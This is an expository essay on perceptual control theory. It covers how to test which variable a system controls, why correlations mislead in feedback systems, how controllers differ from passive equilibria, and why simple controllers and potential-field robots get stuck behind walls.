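Sometimes the only disturbance that can distinguish two hypotheses about what a person is controlling is one the person can't oppose. Marken studied people using a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down some way to its side. They might have been controlling the vertical distance between the two, or the angle of an imaginary line joining them. Widening the horizontal gap changes the angle but not the vertical distance, and people couldn't close the gap because the mouse didn't move the cursor sideways.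 Marken therefore simulated both kinds of controller. At a wider gap, the same vertical distance makes a smaller angle, so a system controlling the angle corrects it more weakly and tracks less well, while a system controlling distance should be unaffected.

The two people Marken tested did track less well as the gap widened towards 20 centimetres. The simulation that controlled the angle accounted for 99% of the variation in their performance across the gaps, and the one that controlled distance accounted for 51%. Two people at five gaps is not much data, and as Marken recognises, people may simply be worse at judging a vertical distance across a wide gap.

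Finally, the disturbance must be slow enough for the system to counteract. Powers limited his to about 0.2 cycles per second, or one swing every five seconds. The thermostat with the five-minute delay has a stability factor of about −31 against the daily swing in outdoor temperature, but about +0.25 against the door that opens and closes on a twenty-minute cycle. A tester who tried only the door would conclude that the thermostat was not keeping the room at 20 degrees.

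Powers used smooth, regular disturbances until a critic suggested that people were memorising them. Someone who had learned the pattern could in principle make the opposite movements without watching the cursor. Powers thought the suggestion far-fetched but switched to a random-number routine that repeated only after 37,000 hours.

### How the test can miss a controlled variable

Even with a fair disturbance, the tester can reject a correct guess, for example because control is weak. A loop with a gain of 0.5 removes only a third of a steady disturbance, and its stability factor would be about −0.6. In short runs, Powers's uncontrolled cursors sometimes scored as well by chance. A longer run would help, because chance scores move towards zero and the loop's score does not.

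A changing reference value is harder to deal with outside the laboratory, where people constantly adjust some goals to reach others. Marken gives the example of someone who does nothing when another person is cold towards them. They may be controlling how close the relationship is but currently want it to be distant, so the coldness causes no error. A warm approach might make them back away at once. If someone doesn't resist one disturbance, the tester should therefore try one in the opposite direction before ruling the variable out.

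The variable may also be one that the tester has never thought of. Marken accepts that nobody can prove a behaviour has no purpose, because the test rules out only the variables that somebody has tried. For example, Powers asked people to hold constant some aspect of the four cursors other than a single cursor's position. Most were baffled at first, but they found that they could keep two cursors level with each other, keep three in a straight line, or hold an angle constant. He counted 16 things that a person could control with the one handle, though only one at a time.

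Suppose a person keeps the first and fourth cursors level, and the tester calculates stability only for the four separate positions. If the disturbances are independent and equally strong, and the person controls perfectly, the first and fourth cursors will each score about −0.7 and the other two about 0. All four scores are within the range that Powers found for uncontrolled cursors in short runs, so the tester would probably conclude that the person was controlling nothing. In a ten-minute run, the two scores of −0.7 would stand out and might lead the tester to look at the distance between those cursors.

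## Why can watching without disturbing mislead?

In a control system, the correlations between variables can be almost the opposite of what the causes would lead one to expect. This can mislead researchers who only record a system's variables and see which ones vary together. They may choose this method because disturbing a system takes effort, and with a national economy or a sick patient it may be impossible or wrong. Correlation, the usual measure of how two variables vary together, runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when they rise and fall together, close to −1 when one rises as the other falls, and close to 0 when a straight line drawn through the data barely helps to predict one from the other.

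### Correlations in a simulated controller

Kennaway simulated the integrating controller, whose action keeps changing for as long as there is an error. He kept the reference value at zero and applied a smooth random disturbance for 1,000 seconds. The disturbance varied over about a second and the controller settled in about a hundredth of a second, so it kept up easily. The controlled variable varied only 1/23 as much as the disturbance. The correlations were:

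| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Action and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and action | No | −0.999 |

When control is nearly perfect, the disturbance affects the action only through the controlled variable, yet that variable correlates with neither of them. Someone with a winter's records from a thermostat that worked this well would find that the heating followed the weather almost perfectly while the indoor temperature correlated with neither, and might conclude that heating does not warm a house.

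The −0.999 simply reflects the action cancelling the disturbance. The 0.002 comes from the way an integrating controller works. With the reference value at zero, the controlled variable p is proportional to the rate at which the action o changes, and over a long run a quantity that stays within limits does not correlate with its own rate of change. If o is measured from its average, the mean of o × do/dt over a run of length T is

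(o_end² − o_start²)/2T

which shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Put less formally, the action passes through any given level on the way up about as often as on the way down.

Kennaway treats the correlation of 0.043 as zero too, because two unrelated disturbances of this kind could correlate about that strongly by chance. But his equations imply a small positive correlation here, roughly equal to the variation in the controlled variable divided by the variation in the disturbance, which is 1/23.2, or 0.043. This correlation comes from the small part of the disturbance that the controller doesn't cancel, so a better controller would make it smaller.

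When Kennaway also let the reference value vary at random, the action correlated with the reference value, the controlled variable and the disturbance at about 0.72 each, ignoring the sign. Its correlation with the error was −0.002, although only the error directly determines the action.

Considering the action and the disturbance together solves this problem only if the researcher can measure every disturbance, because the controlled variable is the sum of the action and the whole disturbance. When Kennaway left out a part that made up a tenth of the disturbance's variance, the correlation between the controlled variable and the sum of everything else fell from 1 to 0.132. The controlled variable moves so little that even a minor unmeasured disturbance varies much more than it does, and better control makes this worse.

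### The faithfulness assumption

Causal discovery methods examine the whole pattern of correlations among variables rather than one pair at a time, including correlations that remain after allowing for other variables. They represent causes as arrows between variables and work out which arrangements of arrows could have produced that pattern. Many of these methods assume *faithfulness*, which means that if one variable affects another, the two will be statistically related unless the arrangement of arrows implies otherwise. Kennaway's slogan for this is "no causation without correlation".

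Faithfulness can fail if a cause affects the same variable by two routes that cancel. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) gives the example of a gene A that affects gene C both directly and through gene B. In a simple linear model, the covariance of A and C is proportional to a + bc, where a is the direct effect, b is the effect of A on B, and c is the effect of B on C. If a is 0.6 and b is −0.8, the two routes cancel only if c is exactly 0.75. The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the effect strengths are random.

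However, Mazaheri and colleagues think cancellations are "very likely" in practice, because compensating pathways arise through evolution in organisms and by design in machines, not at random.

A control loop doesn't need the strengths to match. Doubling Kennaway's k leaves the correlation between the action and the controlled variable at zero, and a longer recording brings the measured correlation closer to zero. In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (2023), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger also separates the two kinds of failure. Weinberger uses a steam-engine governor to argue that the usual defences of faithfulness do not cover systems that hold a quantity steady, and that such systems should be widespread.

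Kennaway concludes that no method that requires faithfulness can be applied to control systems. Weinberger thinks failures of faithfulness don't threaten causal inference, because models at different time scales can still represent the causes correctly. These views are more compatible than they sound. A correct model of a thermostat exists, but that doesn't mean anyone could have worked it out from a winter's records of the thermostat running undisturbed.

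### What later methods can recover

*Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) examines systems with feedback, such as a bath with the tap running and the drain open. If someone enlarges the drain, water leaves faster at first. The level then falls, which lowers the pressure at the drain, until water is again leaving as fast as it enters. Doubling the size of the drain halves the final depth and leaves the final outflow unchanged. Someone who measured baths only after their water levels had settled would therefore find no relation between the size of the drain and the outflow.

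Blom and Mooij draw two graphs for such a system, one for its causes and another for the statistical relations among its settled values, because a single graph may not represent both. They also show that an experimenter can reveal the problem by changing the mechanism that directly produces a variable, such as the drain that produces the outflow, and waiting for the system to settle. If the variable returns to its original value, then under fairly general conditions the system is capable of perfect adaptation, the return to an old value despite a lasting change. This experiment is quite close to the test for the controlled variable, but it does not identify only control systems. A leaky bath also passes, and Kennaway had already pointed out that it is not a control system.

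Blom and Mooij suggest that perfect adaptation might explain why causal-discovery programs, when run on measurements of signalling proteins, reverse some of the arrows in biologists' accepted diagram. Their model reproduces some features of the measurements, but it has many adjustable parameters, and they doubt that the data are sufficient to determine what causes what.

Mazaheri and colleagues recommend relying on interventions from the start. In their gene example, shutting down A alone leaves C unchanged, but shutting down A while holding B fixed changes C, which reveals the direct link. They tested this approach on simulated networks of ten variables with about 25 links. When the networks contained cancelling paths, two methods that relied on correlations made about 15 to 19 errors per network, while the method using only interventions recovered most of the links. But their proofs assume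 that no chain of causes leads back to its starting point, so they don't apply to the thermostat.

Intervening on a controlled variable is also difficult. Kennaway explains that an experimenter who tries to force the variable to a new value either overpowers the controller, which puts it in an atypical state, or just adds another disturbance for it to cancel. Weinberger argues in *Intervening and Letting Go* that some systems in equilibrium need two incompatible causal models, one for when somebody fixes a certain variable and one for when it is free to vary. For example, if a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and an industrial heater holds the room at 25, the thermostat keeps its own heating off whatever the weather. When the industrial heater is removed, the thermostat's heating depends on the weather again.

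### When a disturbance looks like a stimulus

People produce much the same correlations as Kennaway's simulation. In the tracking task that Marken described in his 2008 talk, a person keeps a cursor on a target while a computer disturbs the cursor. The person cannot see the disturbance itself, only its effect on the cursor's position. That position correlated at .03 with the hand's movements and at .12 with the disturbance, yet the hand closely mirrored the disturbance, with a correlation of .991. An online version of the task, Marken's *Nature of Control* (2014), reports this last correlation as negative because the mouse moves against the disturbance.

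Someone who thinks of the cursor as a stimulus and the hand movement as a response could argue that the response is delayed, or too complicated for a simple correlation to detect. Marken tested this by using the same disturbance twice in one run. If some feature of the cursor's movement determined the hand's movement, similar hand movements should have followed similar cursor movements. The hand movements in the two periods correlated at .97, but the cursor movements correlated at only .03.

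The cursor still affects the hand, since people in Powers's experiment lost control of a cursor when he covered it. In a simulation with no random variation, repeating the disturbance would exactly repeat both the cursor's movements and the action. The .03 therefore presumably reflects the person's own small, irregular movements, which differ from one period to the next and make up most of what is left after the person cancels the disturbance. Still, Marken's result shows that a researcher could not have predicted the hand's path by looking for a pattern in the cursor's.

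The disturbance causes the action only through its effect on the controlled variable. A researcher who overlooks that variable will see a nearly perfect relation between the disturbance and the action, and may conclude that the organism senses the disturbance and responds to it as a stimulus, and that this relation reveals how the organism works. Perceptual control theorists call this mistake the *behavioural illusion*, an idea that goes back to Powers's 1978 paper.

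The relation between disturbance and action reveals very little about the person, because at high gain the action is close to r − d, the reference value minus the disturbance, whatever the exact gain. If the experimenter adjusts the equipment so that each millimetre of hand movement moves the cursor two millimetres, the person needs to move only half as far to cancel the same disturbance. A researcher who mistook the disturbance for a stimulus would wrongly conclude that the person had become half as responsive, when only the equipment had changed.

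In Kennaway's example, a candle burning near a thermostat warms the sensor, so the heating turns down and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who knew about the furnace but not the thermostat would see that the furnace produced less heat whenever the candle was lit, and might search the furnace for a device that detects candles.

### Friedman's thermostat

Economists call a version of this problem Milton Friedman's thermostat. In the newspaper article *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) praised the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, for its record since the mid-1980s. He wrote that a chart of inflation before then looked like the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate, and that afterwards it looked like the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat.

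Prices depend on the amount of money and its velocity, roughly how often each dollar is spent in a year. Velocity rose to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and then fell back. The Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity rose and let it reach 7.5% a year as velocity fell, and inflation stayed fairly low throughout. An economist who looked only at money and prices would have seen money growth more than double with little change in inflation. On Friedman's account, inflation was steady because the Federal Reserve had changed money growth by about the right amount to offset the changes in velocity.

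*A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) credits the economist Nick Rowe with popularising the thermostat as a general lesson about correlation and causation, though Friedman was not making a point about correlation. In a blog post that The American Prospect quoted at length, Rowe imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars watching a driver keep a steady speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road both go up and down, but the speed stays the same, so the passenger could easily conclude that neither the pedal nor the hills affect the speed.

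Rowe says two of the usual remedies fail. One is to include both the pedal and the hills in a regression, but they are perfectly correlated, so a regression cannot separate their effects. The other is to watch a less skilful driver. A driver who underestimates hills will press the pedal too little on the way up, so the records will show the car slowing down when the pedal is pressed. Rowe does suggest watching the car on a very steep hill. If it slows even with the pedal to the floor, the passenger can see what hills do when the driver has no more power to oppose them.

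Economists face the same difficulty with the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and how hard the economy is running. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) sets it out in two equations:

π = κx + u

x = d − aπ

Here π is inflation and x is the output gap, or how far output is above its sustainable level. A busier economy raises inflation, so κ is positive. The term u represents rising costs, such as a jump in the price of oil, and d represents disturbances to demand. The number a is how strongly the central bank and the rest of the demand side cut output when inflation rises.

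Suppose κ is 0.5, a is 2, and only costs vary. If u is 2, inflation settles at 1 and the output gap at −2. If u is −2, they settle at −1 and 2. The line through these points has a slope of −0.5, although the true effect of output on inflation is +0.5. The slope is −1/a, so it depends on the policy and not on κ. Once demand varies as well, the correlation reflects both the policy and κ, so it measures neither. Economists therefore look for policy changes that were not responses to the economy, which can serve as disturbances, but a central bank that follows its rule closely makes few such changes.

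### What people see when they watch

People constantly guess each other's goals just by watching. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) tested how well they do this, using a demonstration devised by Powers. Two people stand at a whiteboard, each holding a pen inside one end of a pair of rubber bands knotted together in the middle. The person on the right moves his pen about. The person on the left has secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot on the board, and does so by moving the other pen the opposite way. Both pens draw lines as they move.

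Willett and colleagues showed a 32-second video of this to 102 visitors at university open days and asked what the person on the left had been told to do. None gave the right answer. Some thought the task was to copy the person on the right, or to do the opposite. Others saw a drawing in the line, such as a horse, a map of Crete, or two kangaroos boxing. In an online version, where the introduction mentioned the knot in the middle of the rubber band, 26 of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before got it right.

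A third study, again at an open day, tested whether people missed the goal because they were looking in the wrong place. Willett and colleagues told some viewers to watch the knot as closely as possible and others to watch the left-hand pen. Five of the 40 told to watch the knot named the goal, compared with four of the 39 told to watch the pen. The instruction changed where people said they looked, but not completely. On a scale from 0 (none of the time) to 10 (all of the time), the first group rated their attention to the knot at an average of only 4.8, and their attention to the pen at 4.3. The groups were also small enough that a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the great majority of those told to watch the knot did not see what was happening to it.

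The viewers saw a disturbance the whole time, as the right-hand pen kept pulling at the knot and the knot stayed near the dot. But they couldn't choose the disturbance or stop it, and apparently few of them asked what the left-hand pen was preventing. Willett and colleagues call this failure *control blindness*. They also mention two earlier studies in which people chose from a list of possible intentions. Most people still chose wrongly, so the difficulty of answering an open question is probably not the only cause.

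To show that the drawing was a side effect, Willett and colleagues built a computer model with two control systems, one for the knot's horizontal position and one for its vertical position. They treated each coordinate of the knot as the sum of the two pens' coordinates. The model received the right-hand pen's path from the video and moved its own pen at every step to bring the knot back towards a reference position. The control systems had information about the right-hand pen only through the knot, and they had no picture to draw. After Willett and colleagues adjusted the model's gain, speed and reference positions to fit the video, its pen also drew the kangaroos, along a path that correlated at .98 with the real one and was typically off by about 3% of the pen's range.

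The model fitted best when its reference position was about 33 pixels away from the dot. With the reference exactly on the dot, its typical error was 7% instead of 3%. Willett and colleagues attributed the offset to parallax, because the person was looking at the board from an angle and the knot appeared to be over the dot when it was off to one side. That fits Powers's view that people control what they perceive.

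The model shows that controlling the knot is enough to produce the drawing, but its good fit cannot rule out every other explanation. Someone who deliberately mirrored the right-hand pen would have drawn much the same line. Willett and colleagues already knew the goal, because the person on the left had been given it. An observer who didn't know the goal could test for it by moving the dot. A person controlling the knot would bring it to the new position, while a person mirroring the other pen would carry on as before.

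All three studies used the same short video, so they don't show how often people misjudge goals in ordinary life. Even infants seem to do rather well when the goal is to reach a place. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle, then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle made its familiar jump than when it went straight across, which suggests that they expected it to take the direct path. Infants who had first seen the same jump when the barrier was not blocking the route showed no such difference.

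These infants had advantages over the adults. They could see the small circle reach its destination, and the experimenters changed the conditions for them, much as James did with the card and the wall. The person with the rubber band never arrived anywhere, and succeeded by keeping a knot almost still. It may be easier to recognise a goal that something reaches than one that it maintains. The infants' expectation was sensible but not strictly correct, because the circles were only moving shapes with no goals.

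## How is a controller told apart from a ball in a bowl?

Some things resist disturbances without controlling anything. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, and a board nailed to a wall doesn't move when someone leans on it. James's iron filings can't get around a card to reach a magnet, but once they are on the magnet they resist a light tug, so someone who tested them only by pulling could mistake them for controllers.

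Each of these things is in a *passive equilibrium*, a resting state it returns to through physical forces alone, without sensing anything or using a power supply. The test for the controlled variable is meant to exclude such cases by requiring the tester to show that the system's own actions cancelled the disturbance, but an observer could fairly say that the marble meets this requirement. As a finger pushes it up the side, the slope gets steeper and gravity pushes back harder, until the two forces balance.

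### A spring and a motor that behave alike

Suppose a spring of stiffness k holds a cart at a mark r on a smooth track. If someone pushes the cart with a steady force F, it moves until the spring pulls back equally hard, at a position x where

k(x − r) = F, so x = r + F/k

With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and a push of 10 newtons, the cart comes to rest 5 centimetres from the mark.

Now replace the spring with a position sensor and a motor that pushes the cart with a force of K(r − x), in proportion to the error. The cart settles where

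K(r − x) + F = 0, so x = r + F/K

If K is also 200, this cart stops 5 centimetres from the mark too. If the carts have the same mass and drag, and the motor responds without delay, they obey the same equation of motion and move identically under every push within the motor's strength, so you can't tell them apart by watching them move either.

The thermostat with a gain of 50 also has a passive counterpart. An enormous tank of water at 20 degrees could replace the heater, with heat passing from the tank to the room 50 times as easily as from the room to the outdoors. The room would then settle at 19.61 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 19.41 when it is −10, as it did with the thermostat.

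Kennaway contrasts a ball in a bowl with his integrating controller. If the push on the ball changes slowly and there is some friction, the ball's displacement and the restoring force are both proportional to the push. The three therefore correlate perfectly, and a steady push keeps the ball off centre. With the integrating controller, the controlled variable returns to its reference value and correlates with almost nothing. This comparison does not distinguish the motor-driven cart from the ball, because the cart's action is proportional to its error and its records would look like the ball's.

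The tester has to interfere with the mechanism to tell the carts apart. The table also includes a third cart, whose motor responds to accumulated error as well as present error.

| What the tester does | Spring | Motor, present error only | Motor, accumulated error too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes steadily with 10 newtons | Cart rests 5 cm away | Cart rests 5 cm away | Cart moves away, then returns to the mark |
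| Holds the cart 5 cm from the mark | Steady pull of 10 newtons | Steady pull of 10 newtons | Pull grows until the motor reaches its limit |
| Freezes the sensor's reading, then pushes harder | No sensor to freeze | Cart runs to the end of the track | Cart runs to the end of the track |
| Cuts the power during a push | No change | Cart runs to the end of the track | Cart runs to the end of the track |

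### Which marks do all controllers share?

Kennaway does not count a nail as a control system because it draws on no energy source. The spring holds the cart against a push without an energy supply, whereas the motor uses electricity the whole time. All controllers need energy, but they can take it from their surroundings. A soaring bird, for instance, steers with energy from the moving air.

A power supply is not enough to make something a controller. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, imagines a pendulum with a steel bob that swings above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. Switching off the magnet would weaken the pull towards the centre. But nothing adjusts the current according to where the bob is, so the magnet is just a second source of force, like gravity.

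A controller also needs a sensor, or at least some link from the variable to the action. If a tester breaks this link and leaves the power on, the motor still pushes the cart, but the force no longer depends on the cart's position. The spring has no such link to break, because its stretch directly produces the force.

Controllers can also respond with far more energy than the disturbance supplies. A marble gives back no more energy than the finger put into it, but a candle giving off 80 watts beside a thermostat can make it turn down a heater of several thousand watts. This is common among controllers but not necessary, since the motor that imitates the spring does no more work bringing the cart back than the push did moving it away. A large response does not prove control either, since a mousetrap releases much more energy than the mouse's touch supplies.

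Many controllers have a reference value that someone can change without altering the rest of the system. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 18 takes almost no effort and doesn't change the heater or the walls. A tester can also shift a spring's resting point by moving its anchor, but has to do the work of dragging the attached cart along. Some controllers have no dial, such as an aquarium heater with its temperature fixed at the factory. In living things, a reference value may be hard to find. The LessWrong essay *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback* describes the regulation of hunger as feedback control without a clear set point, comparator or error signal. It points to research on "settling points", a term used in contrast to set points.

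The size of the lasting error is a poor way to tell a controller from a ball in a bowl. Proportional controllers always leave some error under a steady disturbance, while a nailed board, which controls nothing, leaves hardly any. Kennaway treats the board as equivalent to the ball in a bowl, but with a much stiffer restoring force. At a stiffness of a million newtons per metre, a push of 10 newtons would move the board a hundredth of a millimetre. Even an exact return to the old value is weak evidence of control, because the outflow from a leaky bath returns exactly to its old rate after someone enlarges the drain.

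Every controller therefore needs an energy supply and a link through which the controlled variable regulates how that energy is used. The other marks are evidence of control when present, but their absence does not rule it out.

### What does a steam governor keep constant?

The Watt governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines, is a textbook example of control. Weinberger (2025) argues in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that the usual account of the governor is wrong. The engine turns a vertical spindle carrying two heavy balls on hinged arms. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When a mill owner connects another loom, the engine slows, the arms drop, and the valve lets in more steam.

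The governor can't keep the engine's speed exactly constant, although textbooks often say it does. The extra loom needs extra steam for as long as it is running, so the valve must stay further open. The valve stays further open only if the arms stay lower, and they stay lower only if the spindle turns more slowly.

The equation for the arms shows how much the speed changes. At a steady angle θ from the vertical,

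(nω)² cos θ = g/l

where ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g the acceleration due to gravity and l the length of the arms. The speed is therefore proportional to 1/√(cos θ). Suppose the arms are at 60 degrees when the engine makes 100 turns a minute. If the new loom needs enough steam that they have to drop to 57 degrees, the engine settles at about 96 turns a minute.

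Weinberger contrasts this with a controller that can return to an exact speed:

Governor: steam = k(ω_r − ω) + b

Integrating controller: steam = k(ω_r − ω) + k_i × (accumulated error)

In the governor's equation, ω_r is supposed to be the desired speed and b is an amount of steam an engineer sets by hand, but the two matter only through the sum kω_r + b. If k is 1, a desired speed of 100 with a b of 10 gives exactly the same behaviour as a desired speed of 110 with a b of 0. Weinberger concludes that nothing inside the governor corresponds to a desired speed. An integrating controller, by contrast, must contain the set point in some form, because it has to keep track of how far the speed has been from ω_r, and its steam supply stops changing only at that speed. According to Weinberger, engineers did not achieve this kind of control until the 1920s.

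This argument works for the governor but not for every proportional controller. A proportional thermostat with a dial and a comparator has a physical part that sets its reference temperature, even though the room never quite reaches that temperature. Someone who only recorded temperatures and heating might be unable to work out the setting, but could find it by opening the thermostat.

Weinberger thinks it is more accurate to say the governor matches the supply of steam to the load. He compares it to the leaky bath. When someone turns up the tap, the water has to get deeper for the outflow to match the inflow, just as the engine's speed has to change for the steam to match the load.

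If a second hose kept the depth constant, the outflow would no longer match the flow from the tap. If a much stronger engine held the shaft at one speed, the arms would stay at one angle and the steam supply would no longer respond to the looms. Weinberger therefore objects to equating control with an intervention that fixes a variable.

The governor differs from the bath and the pendulum because a small movement of its arms regulates steam that does far more work than the arms could. It also keeps the speed fairly close to one value, as Weinberger accepts, so it controls the speed, if only loosely. Matching steam to load can't be what makes it a controller, because the bath matches its flows without any sensor or regulated power supply. Negative feedback, as mathematicians use the term, doesn't distinguish them either, because, as Weinberger points out, even a simple pendulum has a feedback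 loop that stabilises it.

### Nagel's independence condition

The philosopher Ernest Nagel faced the same problem when he tried to define goal-directed systems. He looked for *plasticity*, the ability to reach a state by different paths or from different starting points, and *persistence*, the ability to adjust when something threatens to prevent it. A marble in a bowl has both, since it returns to the bottom from any side and after any moderate push. Nagel accepted that without a further condition, "well nigh all processes" would count as goal-directed.

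He also required the variables governing the system to be independent, meaning that each can, within limits, take any value regardless of the others' values at that moment. The marble fails this condition because, under the laws of mechanics, its position determines the restoring force. But no law of nature connects a steam engine's speed to the spread of its governor's arms, so if someone disconnects the governor, any speed can occur with any spread.

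Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this independence condition "somewhat obscure", and Bedau finds it hard to say which variables have to be independent. If any two variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band meets the condition, because its length depends on temperature as well as gravity. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes that pendulum, but a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet still meets the condition.

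Bedau then considers whether the restoring forces must also be coordinated. This requirement excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes one of Nagel's own examples, the regulation of water in the blood. In Nagel's simplified description, the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. Both respond to the water concentration in the blood, not to each other, so they are no better coordinated than gravity and the magnet.

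Nagel could instead require the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing forces. But the two are closely balanced in any working controller, so this would exclude the systems he wanted to include. Nagel replied that the condition should ignore any balance that the system creates. Bedau objected that a bowl also creates a balance, and that smashing the bowl ends this balance just as disconnecting the governor does.

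When the governor is disconnected, the engine keeps running and steam still comes through the valve, but the amount of steam no longer depends on the engine's speed. Smashing the bowl, by contrast, removes the surface that made gravity push the marble back, so no restoring action is left to regulate. Nagel's condition works better if it requires a link that can be cut without removing the source of the action.

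The condition also depends on what scientists know. Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that the variables must be independent of one another under the known laws of nature, and that Nagel openly accepted this. In 1961, Nagel pointed out that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

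Bedau's own solution is that goal-directed behaviour must be of value to something. If an animal's organ of balance were a marble-like object in a bowl, the object would roll just as an ordinary marble does, but its movements would serve the animal's goal of staying upright. Bedau's condition may help explain what a goal is, but it doesn't identify controllers, because a thermostat left running in an abandoned house still controls the temperature even if nobody benefits.

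### Frogs with springy muscles

Animals can combine passive equilibrium with control because muscles behave partly like springs. Modern experiments on the wiping reflex, which physiologists once used to argue about the minds of headless frogs, show how hard it can be to tell the two apart.

Fukson and colleagues (1980) studied frogs whose spinal cords had been disconnected from their brains. When they irritated the skin towards the end of a foreleg, electrically or chemically, the frog wiped it with a hind leg. The hind leg first moved to the same intermediate posture wherever the foreleg was, then extended towards the foreleg at a hip angle that depended on the foreleg's position. Because the irritated patch moved with the foreleg, a fixed movement triggered by irritating it would often have missed. The spinal cord must therefore have used information about the foreleg's position.

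Accurate aim does not show that a system can correct for disturbances, however, since a cannon can be aimed at different targets without any means of correcting the shell's path. *Control of mechanically stable movement by spinalized frogs* (Richardson, 2003) tested what happens when something pushes the leg during a wipe. A small robot attached near the ankles of bullfrogs recorded each movement and kept it in one plane. When electrodes in 12 leg muscles detected the start of a wipe, they triggered a brief push from the robot. The ankle still moved to about the place where undisturbed wipes ended.

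Richardson then cut the nerves that carried sensation from the leg to the spinal cord in eight frogs. These frogs still showed "a similar, although weaker, recovery" when they wiped, so the recovery did not depend entirely on sensing the leg's position. Richardson concluded that the muscles' mechanical properties provided a substantial part of the stability, though the weaker recovery suggests that sensation also contributed.

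Unlike an ordinary spring, a muscle uses energy, and the nervous system can change its resting length. The *equilibrium point hypothesis* proposes that the nervous system moves a limb by changing the resting lengths of its muscles, which draws the limb to a new position. A muscle would then have a power supply and an adjustable resting point, like many controllers, but could resist a push without any signal from a sensor, like the spring on the cart. Richardson compares this arrangement to an artificial controller that responds to the present error and how fast it is changing.

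His brief pushes were a weak test by themselves, because a spring and an integrating controller would both recover once the push ended. A steady push would have shown whether the leg could return to its target while the force was still acting. Cutting the sensory nerves was more informative. The result also may not apply to people. Richardson cites two studies in which people made small movements without voluntarily correcting for a disturbance, and in both they failed to reach the intended position.

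Sensation seems to matter more for planning the wipe than for resisting a push. Kargo and Giszter, in *Afferent Roles in Hindlimb Wipe-Reflex Trajectories*, found evidence that sensing the position of the wiping leg strongly affects its path, because the spinal cord coordinates groups of muscles according to where the leg starts. The muscles' springiness can then largely keep the leg on course without the spinal cord having to sense each disturbance.

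## Would a simple controller get round James's wall?

A control system as simple as a thermostat would stop at the wall in James's example, much as the filings stop at the card. Marken holds that Romeo is controlling his distance from Juliet. The wall blocks some of the movements that would shorten that distance, but it does not change the distance itself.

### A robot ten units from its goal

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) on a grid and its goal is at (10, 0). It senses its straight-line distance from the goal, and its reference value for that distance is zero. It moves one unit at a time, up, down, left or right, and always makes the move that shortens the distance most. If no move shortens it, the robot stays put. A wall at x = 5 runs from y = −3 to y = 3.

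The robot goes straight to (4, 0), 6 units from the goal, and halts. The wall blocks the next step forward, and a step up to (4, 1) would increase the distance to 6.08. To get past the end of the wall, the robot would have to climb to (4, 4), where it would be 7.2 units away. It would first get closer than 6 units at (6, 4), six moves after leaving (4, 0).

The same robot resists disturbances well. On open ground it returns to its goal whenever someone pushes it away. Even when it is stuck at (4, 0), it returns there if someone pushes it up to (4, 2), so a tester who didn't know about the goal could easily conclude that (4, 0) was its reference position. Removing the wall would reveal the mistake. So would pushing the robot as far as (4, 4), because its best move from there is to the right, and it would then continue to its goal.

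Some walls don't stop the robot. If the goal were at (10, 5), each step up from (4, 0) would bring the robot closer, and it would slide along the wall and past the end. This wall traps the robot only when the goal is level with some part of it, so getting past one obstacle is weak evidence that the robot will get past the next.

Marken's account would work better if Romeo controlled the length of the shortest open route to Juliet. For the robot, the wall raises this length from 10 units to 11.7, so it does disturb that variable. At (4, 0) the shortest route past the wall is 9.0 units, and a step up reduces it to 8.1, so a robot that controlled route length would not get stuck. But it would have to sense the length of a route it had not yet taken, which is much harder than sensing a distance.

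### Robots steered by imaginary forces

Roboticists ran into this trap in the 1980s. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (Khatib, 1986) steers a robot arm with an *artificial potential field*. The arm moves as if its goal attracted it and nearby obstacles repelled it. A proportional controller produces the attraction. The repulsion starts at a set distance from an obstacle and grows without limit as the arm approaches the surface. The computer can add up these forces fast enough for the arm to avoid moving obstacles detected by a camera.

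When a wall stands squarely between the robot and its goal, the two forces cancel a little way in front of the wall, and the robot stops there. Khatib acknowledged that in cluttered surroundings the field can have local minima, where the robot comes to a stable rest before reaching its goal. Local procedures can get it out of some of them, but he thought difficulties would remain in complex tasks because the method uses only information about what is near the robot. He proposed adding a higher level of control to supply intermediate goals. An intermediate goal at (4, 4) would free the robot on the grid, provided the higher level could work out where to put it.

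Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, describe similar trouble with a robot called CARMEL. A dead end, such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle, could trap it. They tried rules of thumb for escaping, but these tended to produce roundabout paths, so they made the program detect traps and call a planner. They eventually gave up potential fields altogether, and not only because of traps. The combined repulsion from the two sides of a doorway could also turn the robot away. In a narrow corridor, a small projection from one wall made the robot swing from side to side until it crashed.

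### Escaping by following the wall

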